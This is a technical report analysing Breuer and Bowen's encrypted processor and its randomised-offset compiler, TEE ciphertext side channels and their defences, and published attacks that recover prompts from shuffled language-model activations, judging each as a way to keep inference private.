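A TEE decrypts data before the processor computes on them. Peter Breuer, of the American company Hecusys, and Jonathan Bowen, a computer scientist in London, have proposed a processor that exposes a user's data to software only in encrypted form. Its compiler, which translates source code into the processor's instructions, shifts every value under the encryption by a random amount. They designed the system for ordinary programs, not language models.

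### A processor with two modes

Most processors have two modes. The operating system runs in operator mode and can reach all the memory and registers, the small stores that hold the numbers the processor is working on. Users' programs run in user mode, with limited access. In Breuer and Bowen's design, the processor works on encrypted numbers in user mode and on unencrypted numbers, as usual, in operator mode (Breuer, 2019, *Chaotic Compilation for Encrypted Computing*).

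An administrator can therefore inspect any register, but finds only ciphertexts where the user's data are. The key is in the hardware, where no instruction can read it. The operating system can still do its job. For example, it can save a file by copying ciphertexts to disk. Breuer counts an attack as successful if the operator discovers a user's value, or changes it to a chosen one, more often than by chance. Wiping the memory or switching off the machine doesn't count.

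Designs differ in how they add encrypted numbers. HEROIC, a prototype from another group, uses Paillier encryption, in which multiplying two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum of the original numbers. Breuer and Bowen's processor, the KPU, can use AES, which doesn't allow arithmetic on ciphertexts. The KPU therefore decrypts the numbers at the start of a run of arithmetic operations and encrypts the result at the end. *The Secret Processor Will Go to the Ball*, by Breuer, Bowen and colleagues, describes "shadow" registers that hold the decrypted values out of operator mode's reach. The data appear encrypted to all software, although some are decrypted inside the chip.

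### Why ordinary instructions are unsafe

An operator can copy a user's ciphertexts and run instructions on them. Subtracting a number from itself gives an encrypted 0, and dividing it by itself gives an encrypted 1, which can be added repeatedly to get any other number. The operator can also see which way a program branches after a comparison, and can therefore run the binary search that Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos described in 1978.

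In *On the Security of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Encrypted Computing*, Breuer and Bowen (2014) looked for arithmetic that avoids the problem. They call a set of operations safe if no formula built from them gives a known constant when the inputs are unknown. Multiplication and an addition that takes three numbers at once form a safe set. Both operations give an odd result when all their inputs are odd and an even result when all their inputs are even. Any formula built from them does the same, so it cannot always give the same constant.

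Ordinary addition fails this test, since doubling any 32-bit number 32 times gives 0. Division fails too, because it can turn two odd numbers into an even one. For example, 1 divided by 3 rounds down to 0. Breuer and Bowen fix this by adding 1 to the quotient whenever both numbers are odd and the quotient is even, so 13 divided by 3 gives 5 instead of 4. A program can detect the correction by multiplying the quotient by the divisor, because 5 × 3 is more than 13.

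This kind of safety is weak. The corrected division still gives 1 for x/x unless x is 0, which counts as "safe" because the result isn't the same for every input. Breuer and Bowen point out that multiplying a number by itself 2³² times gives 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, so an operator who guesses 1 is right half the time. They describe their result as a minimal formal guarantee.

Another problem is that programmers use 0 and 1 far more than other constants. An operator who knows this could look for the most common values in a program and might use their ciphertexts to help attack the encryption.

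### A random offset for every value

The later design deals with both problems by changing the numbers the program works with. The compiler plans a random offset for each register and memory location, before and after every instruction, and then adjusts the constants in the instructions so that the program still works.

Suppose a program computes y = x + 1, and x is 5:

| | Offset of x | Offset of y | Register for x | Constant in the instruction | Register for y |
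|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compiler | none | none | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| First compilation | 17 | 42 | 22 | 26 | 48 |
| Second compilation | −3 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 14 |

The constant is 1 plus y's offset minus x's offset. In the first compilation, it is 1 + 42 − 17 = 26. The processor adds 26 to 22 and gets 48, and the user subtracts 42 to get the answer, 6. Neither the processor nor the operator has the offsets.

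The two registers and the constant are encrypted. Both times, the operator sees one addition instruction that reads a ciphertext and writes another. More generally, all compilations of a program run the same instructions in the same order, follow the same branches, and differ only in their encrypted numbers.

Multiplication needs three constants. The instruction computes

(r₁ − k₁) × (r₂ − k₂) + k₀,

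where r₁ and r₂ are the registers' contents. To multiply 6 by 7 with offsets of 10 and 20, the registers hold 16 and 27. If the planned offset of the result is 5, the instruction computes (16 − 10) × (27 − 20) + 5 = 47, which stands for 42. With constants like these in every arithmetic instruction, subtracting a number from itself no longer gives 0 but some number the operator doesn't know.

#### Loops and branches

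*An Information Entropy Calculus for Stochastically Compiled Programs* (Breuer and Pickin, 2019) shows how offsets can make one loop look like another. The first loop runs while x < y + z + 1, adding 2 and then 3 to x on each pass. The second runs while X < Y + Z + 8, subtracting 1 from X and then adding 6.

These two loops do the same computation with different offsets. x equals X + 4 at the start of each pass and X + 7 halfway through, while y always equals Y + 5 and z always equals Z + 6. If x starts at 0, with y = 3 and z = 4, then x takes the values 0, 2, 5, 7 and 10, while X takes the values −4, −5, 1, 0 and 6. Both loops stop after two passes, and someone watching only one of them can't tell whether it is the one the programmer wrote.

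The offset of x has to be 4 again at the end of each pass, because the next pass uses the same instructions. Offsets also have to be the same wherever two paths through a program meet, such as after an "if" statement, so the compiler adds instructions at the end of each path to make them match. An instruction that only copies a number leaves its offset unchanged.

The operator can see whether a program jumps at a branch. To hide whether the original condition was true, the compiler randomly replaces some conditions with their opposites and swaps the two paths. Breuer compares this to garbled circuits, in which the evaluator can't tell whether a key stands for 0 or 1.

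In one published example, the source code contains no constants except 0 and 1, but the compiled program has constants such as −86,921,031.

### Four conditions on the instructions

The compiler can provide these offsets only if the processor's instructions allow it. In their 2017 paper on the compiler, Breuer and colleagues set four conditions:

1. Each instruction is a black box. The operator can see what goes in and what comes out but no intermediate steps, not even indirectly through cache activity or power use.
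2. Each instruction reads and writes encrypted data.
3. The compiler can shift each input and output of an instruction by any amount, by changing encrypted constants inside the instruction. Copying is the one exception.
4. The encrypted constants in instructions never coincide with encrypted data in registers or memory.

Conventional instructions don't meet the third condition. An instruction that adds two registers, for example, has no constant to adjust. Breuer and colleagues therefore designed a "fused anything and add" instruction set, in which every arithmetic instruction carries the constants it needs. They adapted it from OpenRISC, an open processor design with about 200 instructions.

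The fourth condition stops an operator from taking an encrypted constant out of a program and calculating with it. The processor pads constants and data differently before encrypting them, so it can tell them apart. Breuer later extended the rule to constants from different kinds of instruction, or from different positions within an instruction. If an operator moves a constant to the wrong place, the processor silently produces nonsense.

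### What the theorems say

Breuer adapts the guessing game for encryption to a whole computation:

1. The operator chooses a program and its input.
2. The user compiles them twice, with different offsets, and shows the operator both versions unencrypted.
3. The user encrypts both versions and runs them on the processor.
4. The operator watches, interferes and experiments, then says which is which.

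In the example, the operator knows that one version uses 22, 26 and 48 and the other uses 2, 12 and 14, and has to match each set of numbers to its ciphertexts. Breuer's theorem is that the operator can't do better than by attacking the encryption directly. If the encryption is secure, the operator has a one-half chance of being right. The theorem therefore gives semantic security only if the encryption itself is secure.

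The main idea of the proof is to suppose that an operator has a method for working out a program's result from what the processor does. The program is then changed by adding 7 to every value under the encryption and adjusting the constants to match. In the first compilation, the registers would hold 29 and 55 instead of 22 and 48, and the constant would still be 26. The operator would see the same instructions and branches and equally unreadable ciphertexts, so the method would have to give the same answer. But the result would be 7 higher, so the method must be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

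By the same reasoning, any single number in the computation is equally likely, across compilations, to have any of the 2³² possible values, whatever the programmer intended.

#### More than one number

A guarantee about single numbers doesn't cover the relationships between them. Breuer (2019), in *Compiled Obfuscation for Data Structures in Encrypted Computing*, gives the example of a program that adds a number to itself. Without offsets, an operator who can't read either number still knows that the result is twice the input. If the numbers have two bits each, only four of the 16 possible pairs can occur. Breuer therefore requires the compiler to introduce as much fresh randomness as possible in every arithmetic instruction that writes a result.

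Breuer and Pickin (2019), in *A Calculus of Chaos in Stochastic Compilation*, calculate how much randomness this gives. They measure it as entropy, where 32 bits means 2³² equally likely possibilities. A run of a program has

32 × (n + i) bits,

where n is the number of different arithmetic instructions that write a result and i is the number of inputs. Instructions that only bring offsets into line where paths meet don't all count separately. The program y = x + 1 has one such instruction and one input, so it has 64 bits. Every possible pair of 32-bit numbers is equally likely to be in its two registers.

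The chance that m numbers from independent points in a run have any particular set of values is 1 in 2³²ᵐ. Two points aren't independent if the program copies the number at one to the other, or if they must share an offset where two paths meet. Breuer and Pickin also prove that no compiler that translates a program piece by piece can introduce more entropy by changing the constants.

Repeating a loop adds no new randomness, because the offsets are the same on every pass. For example, if a loop adds 3 to a total each time, the total under the encryption might start at a random value such as 1,003, but it would still rise by 3 on each pass, to 1,006 and then 1,009. Breuer acknowledges that such a pattern could help someone attack a cipher that is vulnerable to it.

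As a theoretical solution, Breuer imagines a compiler that writes out every pass of a loop as separate code, each with its own offsets. The loop-free code grows exponentially with the processor's word length, so an operator with a realistic amount of time never reaches a repeated offset. Breuer offers only a proof sketch and says the programs would be too long to be practical. Breuer also suggests that the argument might hold without encryption, a possibility that *(Un)Encrypted Computing and Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2018) examines.

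### Encrypted memory addresses

Memory addresses are numbers that a program calculates, so in user mode they are encrypted too. But one address can have many ciphertexts. If a program stores a number using one encryption of address 123 and later reads it back using another, it reads from a different location and gets the wrong number. Breuer calls this hardware aliasing.

Decrypting the addresses would solve the problem, but an operator could then use a piece of encrypted data as an address and learn the data's value by seeing which memory location is accessed.

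*Safe and Chaotic Compilation for Hidden Deterministic Hardware Aliasing* (Breuer, 2019) notes that a copy of an encrypted address leads to the same memory location as the original, and so does an exact repeat of the calculation that produced it. The compiler therefore makes the program calculate an address in exactly the same way every time it reads from that address. If a variable is five places after some starting address, the program always adds 5 in one step, because adding 2 and then 3 could give a different ciphertext, which may lead to a different location.

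Each time the program writes to a variable, the compiler can switch to a new ciphertext for the variable's address, which moves the variable to a new location. The operator can still see which location the program uses, so this varies the access pattern between compilations but doesn't hide it. Switching also leaves behind old addresses, which the compiler has to release so that they don't fill up the processor's address table.

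Arrays are harder because the program decides which entry it needs only while it is running. Each entry has its own offset and encrypted address. The compiler produces code that tests whether the index is 0, then whether it is 1, and so on, then uses the matching address and offset. Access time grows with the length of the array, or with the logarithm of the length if the compiler arranges the tests more cleverly.

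A single offset for the whole array would make reading faster. But whenever the program gave one entry a new offset, it would have to rewrite all the others, and the rewriting would add no entropy.

### What the proposal leaves out

The theorems assume that the hardware doesn't leak. Breuer assumes that existing defences take care of power use and the quality of the hardware's random numbers. Breuer and colleagues say engineers can prevent leaks through the cache and power supply, and don't analyse these leaks further. In *The Secret Processor Will Go to the Ball*, they claim that encrypted arithmetic always takes the same time and power. Whoever builds the chip must therefore meet the first of the four conditions, and the proofs don't show that any chip does.

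The operator can see every instruction's address, which registers it uses, and its opcode, the part that distinguishes an addition from a multiplication. The operator can therefore follow the program's structure and count the passes through a loop. A language model's architecture would be as visible as it is under FHE.

New data also need a new compilation. Breuer describes a workflow in which the user compiles the program and its data, sends both to the processor and gets the output back. The hospital would need a trusted machine to recompile the model for every prompt, with new offsets and new ciphertexts for all 8 billion weights, and send the result to the cloud each time.

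Breuer's "user" also owns the program and the data and holds the key to both. If the developer and the hospital are separate organisations, they have the same problem as with a single FHE key.

### Prototypes and later work

Breuer and colleagues compare the speeds of encrypted processors to that of a classic Pentium, an Intel chip from the 1990s:

| Processor | Encryption | Speed of an equivalent Pentium |
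|---|---|---|
| KPU, simulated | RC2, 64-bit | 583 MHz |
| KPU, simulated | AES, 128-bit | 433 MHz |
| CryptoBlaze | Paillier | about 0.25 MHz, not counting branches |
| HEROIC | Paillier, 2,048-bit | 0.025 MHz |

CryptoBlaze's figure leaves out branches because the processor sends each one over the internet for the user to decide.

The KPU's speeds come from a detailed software simulation that assumes a 1 GHz clock, not from a chip. On Dhrystone, an old benchmark of simple operations, the simulated processor scored 104 with AES and 199 without encryption, so encryption roughly halved its speed. A real 1 GHz Pentium M, a laptop chip, scored between 418 and 1,580, depending on compiler settings.

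These measurements don't include the protections described above. Breuer and colleagues made them with an adapted version of an ordinary compiler, when they still planned to add the new instructions to the KPU. Breuer and Pickin say randomised programs run no slower than normal ones except when accessing arrays, but a language model stores its weights in very large arrays.

Even without that delay, the KPU would be slow for a language model. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion multiplications and 8 billion additions for each token. At one instruction per cycle, a 1 GHz processor would take at least 16 seconds per token. The AES version also stores each 32-bit number as a 128-bit ciphertext, so the weights would take up 128 gigabytes instead of 16.

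By late 2019, the compiler could handle nearly all of the C programming language, but programmers had to state which array each pointer (a variable that holds an address) could point into. The largest program it had compiled correctly was a 22,000-line test of floating-point arithmetic. The group does not report running a neural network.

No one appears to have independently evaluated the compiler or its proofs, and the theory seems to have stopped developing after 2019. Breuer and colleagues' 2017 paper has seven citations in the Scopus database, according to a university record.

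Other researchers have continued to work on similar hardware. Semiconductor Engineering's *Formal Verification Of a Sequestered Encryption Architecture* reports on a paper from Princeton, the University of Michigan and Lafayette College about verifying processors in which software handles only encrypted data and users have to trust only a small part of the hardware. Lu's student research paper *Alcatraz* describes a design that decrypts data only inside a small trusted circuit, which does the arithmetic and encrypts the result. Neither paper is about the compiler.

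## Whether the randomisation adds protection

How much protection the random offsets add depends on what the operator can do with the ciphertexts. An FHE server computes on ciphertexts but never learns a result. The operator of an encrypted processor can see which way a program branches, and someone watching a TEE's memory can see when a ciphertext repeats. Breuer has suggested that the offsets might be enough without encryption.

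### Under FHE

Breuer argues that FHE without offsets lacks semantic security. In a scheme that encrypts single bits, an operator who always guesses 0 for the AND of two random bits is right 75% of the time. A random offset on each result would make every value under the encryption equally likely.

This argument misreads the definition of semantic security, which guarantees only that a ciphertext gives the operator no new information. Anyone who knows that the program computes an AND can guess 0 and be right 75% of the time without seeing a ciphertext. The offset doesn't change this. It makes the encrypted bit 0 half the time, but once the user removes the offset, the answer is still 0 in three cases out of four.

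Breuer also points out that adding an encrypted bit to itself always gives an encrypted 0. In public-key FHE, this gives the server nothing new, because it can already make an encrypted 0 with the public key. Known constants are dangerous on an encrypted processor because the operator can compare them with other numbers and see the result, whereas an FHE server gets the result of a comparison only as another ciphertext.

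If an operator broke the encryption, the offsets would hide little of a language model's work, because most of that work is multiplication, and the constants in a multiplication instruction reveal the offsets. An operator who decrypted only a register and found 48 wouldn't know that it stood for 6, but the operator could decrypt the program's constants too. In the previous section's example, the registers held 16 and 27, and the instruction computed (16 − 10) × (27 − 20) + 5. The constants 10 and 20 have to equal the offsets of the two inputs, or the product would be wrong, so an operator who can read all five numbers can see that the program is multiplying 6 by 7.

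A partial break might need ciphertexts whose contents the attacker already knows. The offsets hide common values such as 0 and 1, which makes such ciphertexts harder to find in a program. This doesn't help with public-key FHE, because anyone can use the public key to make as many of them as they like.

Offsets also work poorly with CKKS. A 32-bit offset hides a 32-bit number completely because the sum wraps round, but numbers in CKKS slots don't wrap. An offset would have to be far larger than an activation to hide it, so the server would need extra digits of precision. The server would also have to remove the offset before each softmax or SiLU, because the polynomials that replace these functions are accurate only over a limited range.

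### On an encrypted processor

The case for offsets is much better on an encrypted processor, where the operator can copy ciphertexts and run instructions on them. Breuer gives the example of 2 + 2 = 2 × 2. Suppose the operator adds a ciphertext to itself, multiplies it by itself, and gets matching results. Among ordinary whole numbers, this happens only with 0 and 2, so the operator has narrowed the number to two possibilities without attacking the encryption.

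When the instructions contain secret constants, the operator learns much less from a match. If the register holds 5, adding it to itself with the constant −4 gives 5 + 5 − 4 = 6, and a multiplication can also give (5 − 3) × (5 − 3) + 2 = 6. The operator can't read the constants, so it can't tell this case from the one where the register holds 2.

The argument is sound as long as the processor meets Breuer's four conditions. Without the offsets, the operator could find any number with the binary search described earlier. The design therefore needs the offsets, but they fix a weakness that FHE doesn't have.

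The first condition is the hardest to meet. Breuer explains it as "no side-channels" and gives Meltdown and Spectre as examples of what can go wrong. These attacks, published in 2018, exploit processors that start instructions before knowing whether the program needs them. An abandoned instruction can leave traces of secret data in the processor's cache.

The offsets give some protection against a leaky chip, but only for certain instructions. To add 1 to 5 in the earlier example, the processor adds 26 to 22, and the real numbers never appear. To multiply 6 by 7, it first subtracts the offsets, so a circuit that follows the published formula multiplies the real values. If the circuit's power use depends on those values, someone measuring it learns about them, whatever offsets the compiler chose. Running a language model consists largely of multiplications, so the hospital would have to trust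 the chip's maker much as it does with a TEE.

### Masks for memory that repeats itself

In many current TEEs, writing the same value to the same address gives the same ciphertext, and an observer can learn from the repetition. Random masks can prevent this, and there is good experimental evidence that randomisation works here.

Even careful programs leak this way. Suppose a program has to swap two numbers if a secret bit is 1 and leave them alone if it is 0. To avoid revealing the bit through timing, it writes to both locations in either case. But when the bit is 0 it writes back the old values, so the ciphertexts change only if the bit is 1, and anyone who can see the encrypted memory can learn the bit.

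*Cipherfix* (Wichelmann, Pätschke and colleagues, 2022) removes these patterns by combining each secret value with a fresh random mask before writing it to memory. The program keeps the mask in a separate part of memory and uses it to recover the value later. The tool finds the instructions that handle secrets by running the program on random inputs and tracking the secret data through it. It then rewrites those instructions in the compiled program, so the developer doesn't need to recompile it.

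Protected programs took 2.4 to 17.5 times as long on average as unprotected ones, depending on the version of Cipherfix and how it generated the masks. The faster versions still leaked a little. A one-byte mask has only 256 possible values, so a repeat is likely within a few dozen writes. One program, which used a library to encrypt 16 kilobytes of data, wrote single bytes more than 800,000 times, and the test found several thousand repeats. They all disappeared in a slower version that masks four bytes at a time.

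Later tools are faster. *Zebrafix* (Pätschke, Wichelmann and Eisenbarth, 2025) uses counters instead of random masks. Its compiler fills half of each 16-byte block with data and the other half with a counter that goes up by one at every write, so a block can't repeat until after 2⁶⁴ writes. Counting is much quicker than generating random numbers, but the programs used about five times as much memory. *CipherGuard* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses random numbers again but has the compiler insert them, and one version keeps some secrets in registers so that the program writes fewer of them to memory.

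*Counters and Nonces for Mitigating Ciphertext Side Channels* (Peters, Alich and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the memory encryption itself. Fetching a fresh random number or counter from memory at every access would normally be slow. The proposed design avoids most of this delay by storing the value in the space that server memory reserves for error correction.

| Method | Running time compared with the original | What is left to deal with |
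|---|---|---|
| Cipherfix | 2.4–17.5 times | repeated one-byte masks in the faster versions |
| Zebrafix | 1.3 times | about 25 unprotected writes, and temporary values the compiler moves to memory |
| CipherGuard | 1.76–3.10 times | code that the test runs never reached |
| Peters and colleagues | about 1.02 times | changes to the processor's memory encryption |

The first three rows are averages over different sets of programs, so they aren't directly comparable. On the same three programs, Pätschke and colleagues report 1.3 for Zebrafix and 4.2 and 21.8 for two versions of Cipherfix. These tests mostly used encryption and signature routines. For a language model, the protection would have to cover the activations and KV cache, which change constantly. The weights are less of a problem because the machine writes them to memory once and then only reads them.

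AMD has also made the leak harder to exploit. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the company's TEE, current processors can stop other software from reading the ciphertexts. A customer can require this feature and check in the attestation that it is on. The feature doesn't stop someone from reading the ciphertexts with a device on the memory bus, as the attacks by Chuang and colleagues showed.

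Unlike these masks, Breuer's offsets wouldn't hide when a program writes the same value to an address again. The compiler chooses the offsets before the program runs, so a loop that writes one patient's result after another to the same address uses the same offset every time. Where the operator would see the ciphertexts A, B, A, A without offsets, it would see C, D, C, C with them, and could still tell which patients had the same result. Cipherfix and Zebrafix avoid this by changing something at every write.

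### Offsets without encryption

Breuer suggests that the offsets might protect data even if the operator can read every register. If a register holds 2, the user may have meant 3, with an offset of −1, or 14, with an offset of −12. The operator has no reason to prefer one over the other. Breuer compares this to garbled circuits, where an observer can't interpret the wires' values without knowing how they were scrambled.

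The argument relies on the imaginary compiler that writes out every pass of a loop separately, and writing out every pass isn't practical. The argument also applies only as the processor's word length grows without limit, so it gives no guarantee for a particular length, such as 32 bits.

The comparison with garbled circuits doesn't work, because they rely on encryption at every gate. In Breuer's unencrypted version, the operator can read the constants in every instruction, and a multiplication's constants are the offsets of its inputs. Breuer's loop-free programs need multiplication even to choose between two results x and y, because they replace the branch with tx + (1 − t)y, where t is 1 or 0.

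Comparisons also reveal information, so avoiding multiplication doesn't solve the problem. The previous section described two loops that do the same computation with different offsets. At the start, the first compares x = 0 with a limit of 8, and the second compares X = −4 with a limit of 4. In both cases the variable is 8 below the limit. The compiler has to preserve this distance for the comparison to be correct. If a program tested whether a patient's blood sugar was above a threshold, an operator who could read the registers would see exactly how far above or below it was.

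Secret sharing protects data with random numbers instead of encryption, but only because no single server holds all the shares. Breuer's program has to run entirely on one machine, so the operator sees all the information the machine uses to keep the answer correct.

#### What is known about hiding programs

Van Dijk and Juels based their impossibility result on a 2001 theorem by Barak and colleagues about program obfuscation, which means hiding secrets inside a program that anyone can read and run. The theorem rules out a perfect obfuscator that works for every program.

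Barak and colleagues' proof uses two programs. The first, a lock, returns a secret message if you give it the right password and 0 otherwise. The second, a tester, takes a program as input, runs it on that password, and outputs 1 if it returns the secret message. If you could only submit inputs to the lock and see its outputs, you would have practically no chance of finding the password or making a program that passes the test. But if you have a copy of the lock, however well scrambled, you can give it to the tester and get 1. So a working copy always lets you do something you couldn't do from the lock's outputs alone. They then combined the two programs into one that can't be obfuscated.

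The theorem doesn't directly refute Breuer's claim, because the output still has an offset that only the user knows. As with van Dijk and Juels's result, this defence fails if the operator is working with a customer.

*(Un)Encrypted Computing and Indistinguishability Obfuscation* leaves the inputs and outputs without offsets, so anyone can run the program, and examines whether the method achieves the weaker goal of indistinguishability obfuscation. An indistinguishability obfuscator scrambles any two programs that have the same size and always give the same answers so that nobody can feasibly tell the scrambled versions apart. For example, one program might compute (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1. The 2001 theorem doesn't rule this out, and Jain, Lin and Sahai described such an obfuscator in 2020, with a proof that relies on several well-studied hard problems.

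Breuer's compiler makes copies of the same source code look alike, which is much easier than making different programs for the same function look alike. Such programs usually take different numbers of steps, and the offsets don't hide that. Breuer and Bowen try to get round this with a virtual machine, a program that runs other programs. Its only kind of instruction adds a constant, compares the result with another number and jumps. They compile the virtual machine with secret offsets and give it the real program as data. The two-page paper leaves open whether this is enough.

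Even a perfect indistinguishability obfuscator wouldn't guarantee that a model's weights stay secret. Its definition covers only comparisons between programs that give the same answers, and doesn't limit what someone can extract from one of them.

### Shuffled activations

Researchers have also tried shuffling the activations of real language models, rather than adding offsets, and letting a server work on them unencrypted. Many of a model's operations still work after shuffling. SiLU, for instance, treats each number separately, so applying it to a shuffled list gives the right results in shuffled order. This avoids much of the overhead of MPC. PermLLM uses this method for the nonlinear steps, and STIP, by Yuan and colleagues, also relies on shuffling.

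An observer can identify the text a language model is processing without finding the right order of the shuffled numbers. Shuffling (5, 2, 9) into (9, 5, 2) leaves the same three numbers, and in a language model those numbers are distinctive enough to identify the text that produced them. This is possible even though there are far too many orders to try, which was the argument made for these schemes. A list of 4,096 numbers can be arranged in so many ways that the count has more than 13,000 digits.

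Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden No More*, recovered prompts almost perfectly from a model's activations when the weights were public, and showed that shuffling and added noise often fail to prevent this. An observer can check a guess by running the model on it and comparing the activations. Because each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, the observer can guess the prompt one token at a time.

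A companion paper, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), reports an attack on two open models that an honest-but-curious operator could carry out. With activations in their original order, the attack recovered all 1,000 prompts from Gemma 2 at each of the six layers tested, and at least 99.7% of them from Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts had at most 50 tokens, but a few longer ones gave similar results. The attack worked nearly as well on three kinds of shuffled activations, including those used in PermLLM and STIP.

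Thomas and colleagues proposed Cascade as a defence. It divides the tokens of a prompt among several parties so that none sees all the activations. They found that it resisted their own attack and earlier ones. Its protection is weaker than MPC's guarantee because someone may find a better attack. It also depends on the parties not pooling what they have.

*When Shuffling Fails* (2026) extends the attack to scrambled KV caches. In tests on 602 prompts, the attacker estimated how the secret scrambling worked, then recovered every token. When the defender changed the secrets, the attacker recovered only 0.4% of the tokens with the old estimates, but 100% after making new ones. New schemes continue to appear, such as the one in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026), which cites *Hidden No More*.

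These attacks don't apply directly to Breuer's compiler, because a random offset changes the numbers themselves and not just their order. But they cast doubt on an argument that both approaches use, that the data is safe because there are a huge number of equally likely secrets. This is true only if everything the observer sees fits all of those secrets equally well.

### Access patterns and timing

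All compiled copies of a program run the same instructions in the same order, so the offsets don't hide what the operator can learn from that order. If a program takes longer for a longer prompt, so does every copy. If a mixture-of-experts model runs different code for different experts, the operator can still see when two tokens use the same expert.

To look up a token, Breuer's compiled programs test the possible table indexes in turn. In the simplest version, the program stops when it finds a match, so an operator who sees it stop at the sixth test knows that the index was 5. In the faster version, which works like a search through a sorted list, the same token takes the same path every time within one compilation, so the operator can see where tokens recur, as in a simple substitution cipher. Breuer says that a lookup should ideally appear to read every entry, or at least many of them.

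Ascend, an encrypted processor from 2012, went further to address this problem. It used oblivious RAM to hide the addresses and sent signals to memory on a timetable fixed in advance. According to Breuer, this made programs run 12 to 13.5 times slower than on the same processor without encryption.

Leaks of this kind matter for real models. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) reliably recovered prompts from virtual machines protected by Intel's TEE. They needed only a single recording of which parts of memory a machine used while it split a prompt into tokens. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes recovering a neural network's weights from a TEE by exploiting software whose branches and memory accesses depended on the numbers it was processing. That attack needs many queries with extreme inputs, so limiting queries makes it harder. Rewriting the activation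 functions so that they always take the same steps is more reliable.

*Obelix* (Wichelmann, Rabich and colleagues, 2025) compares the available defences against an operator who can pause a TEE after every instruction. Changing the ciphertext at every write stops leaks through repeated ciphertexts, but not what the operator learns from timing or from pausing the program. Code that always takes the same steps protects the data against both, but still leaks through repeated ciphertexts and lets the operator work out which algorithm is running.

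Their own tool, Obelix, is meant to stop all of these leaks. It cuts a program into blocks that look the same from outside, and fetches both the blocks and the data through oblivious RAM. This made programs about 160 to 100,000 times slower, depending on the program and the settings. A tiny matrix multiplication, the test closest to what a language model does, took 38 microseconds instead of 0.053, or about 700 times as long. A language model has little need for this much protection if its design is public, because most of its steps are the same for every prompt.

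Nobody appears to have compiled a neural network with Breuer's method. An ordinary program for a language model would multiply matrices in loops, so the offsets would repeat on every pass. Giving every operation its own offsets would mean writing out about 8 billion multiplications and 8 billion additions for each token. Each multiplication has three encrypted constants and each addition has one. At 16 bytes each, the constants alone would take up about 512 gigabytes per token. A 100-token answer that never reused an offset would need about 51 terabytes.
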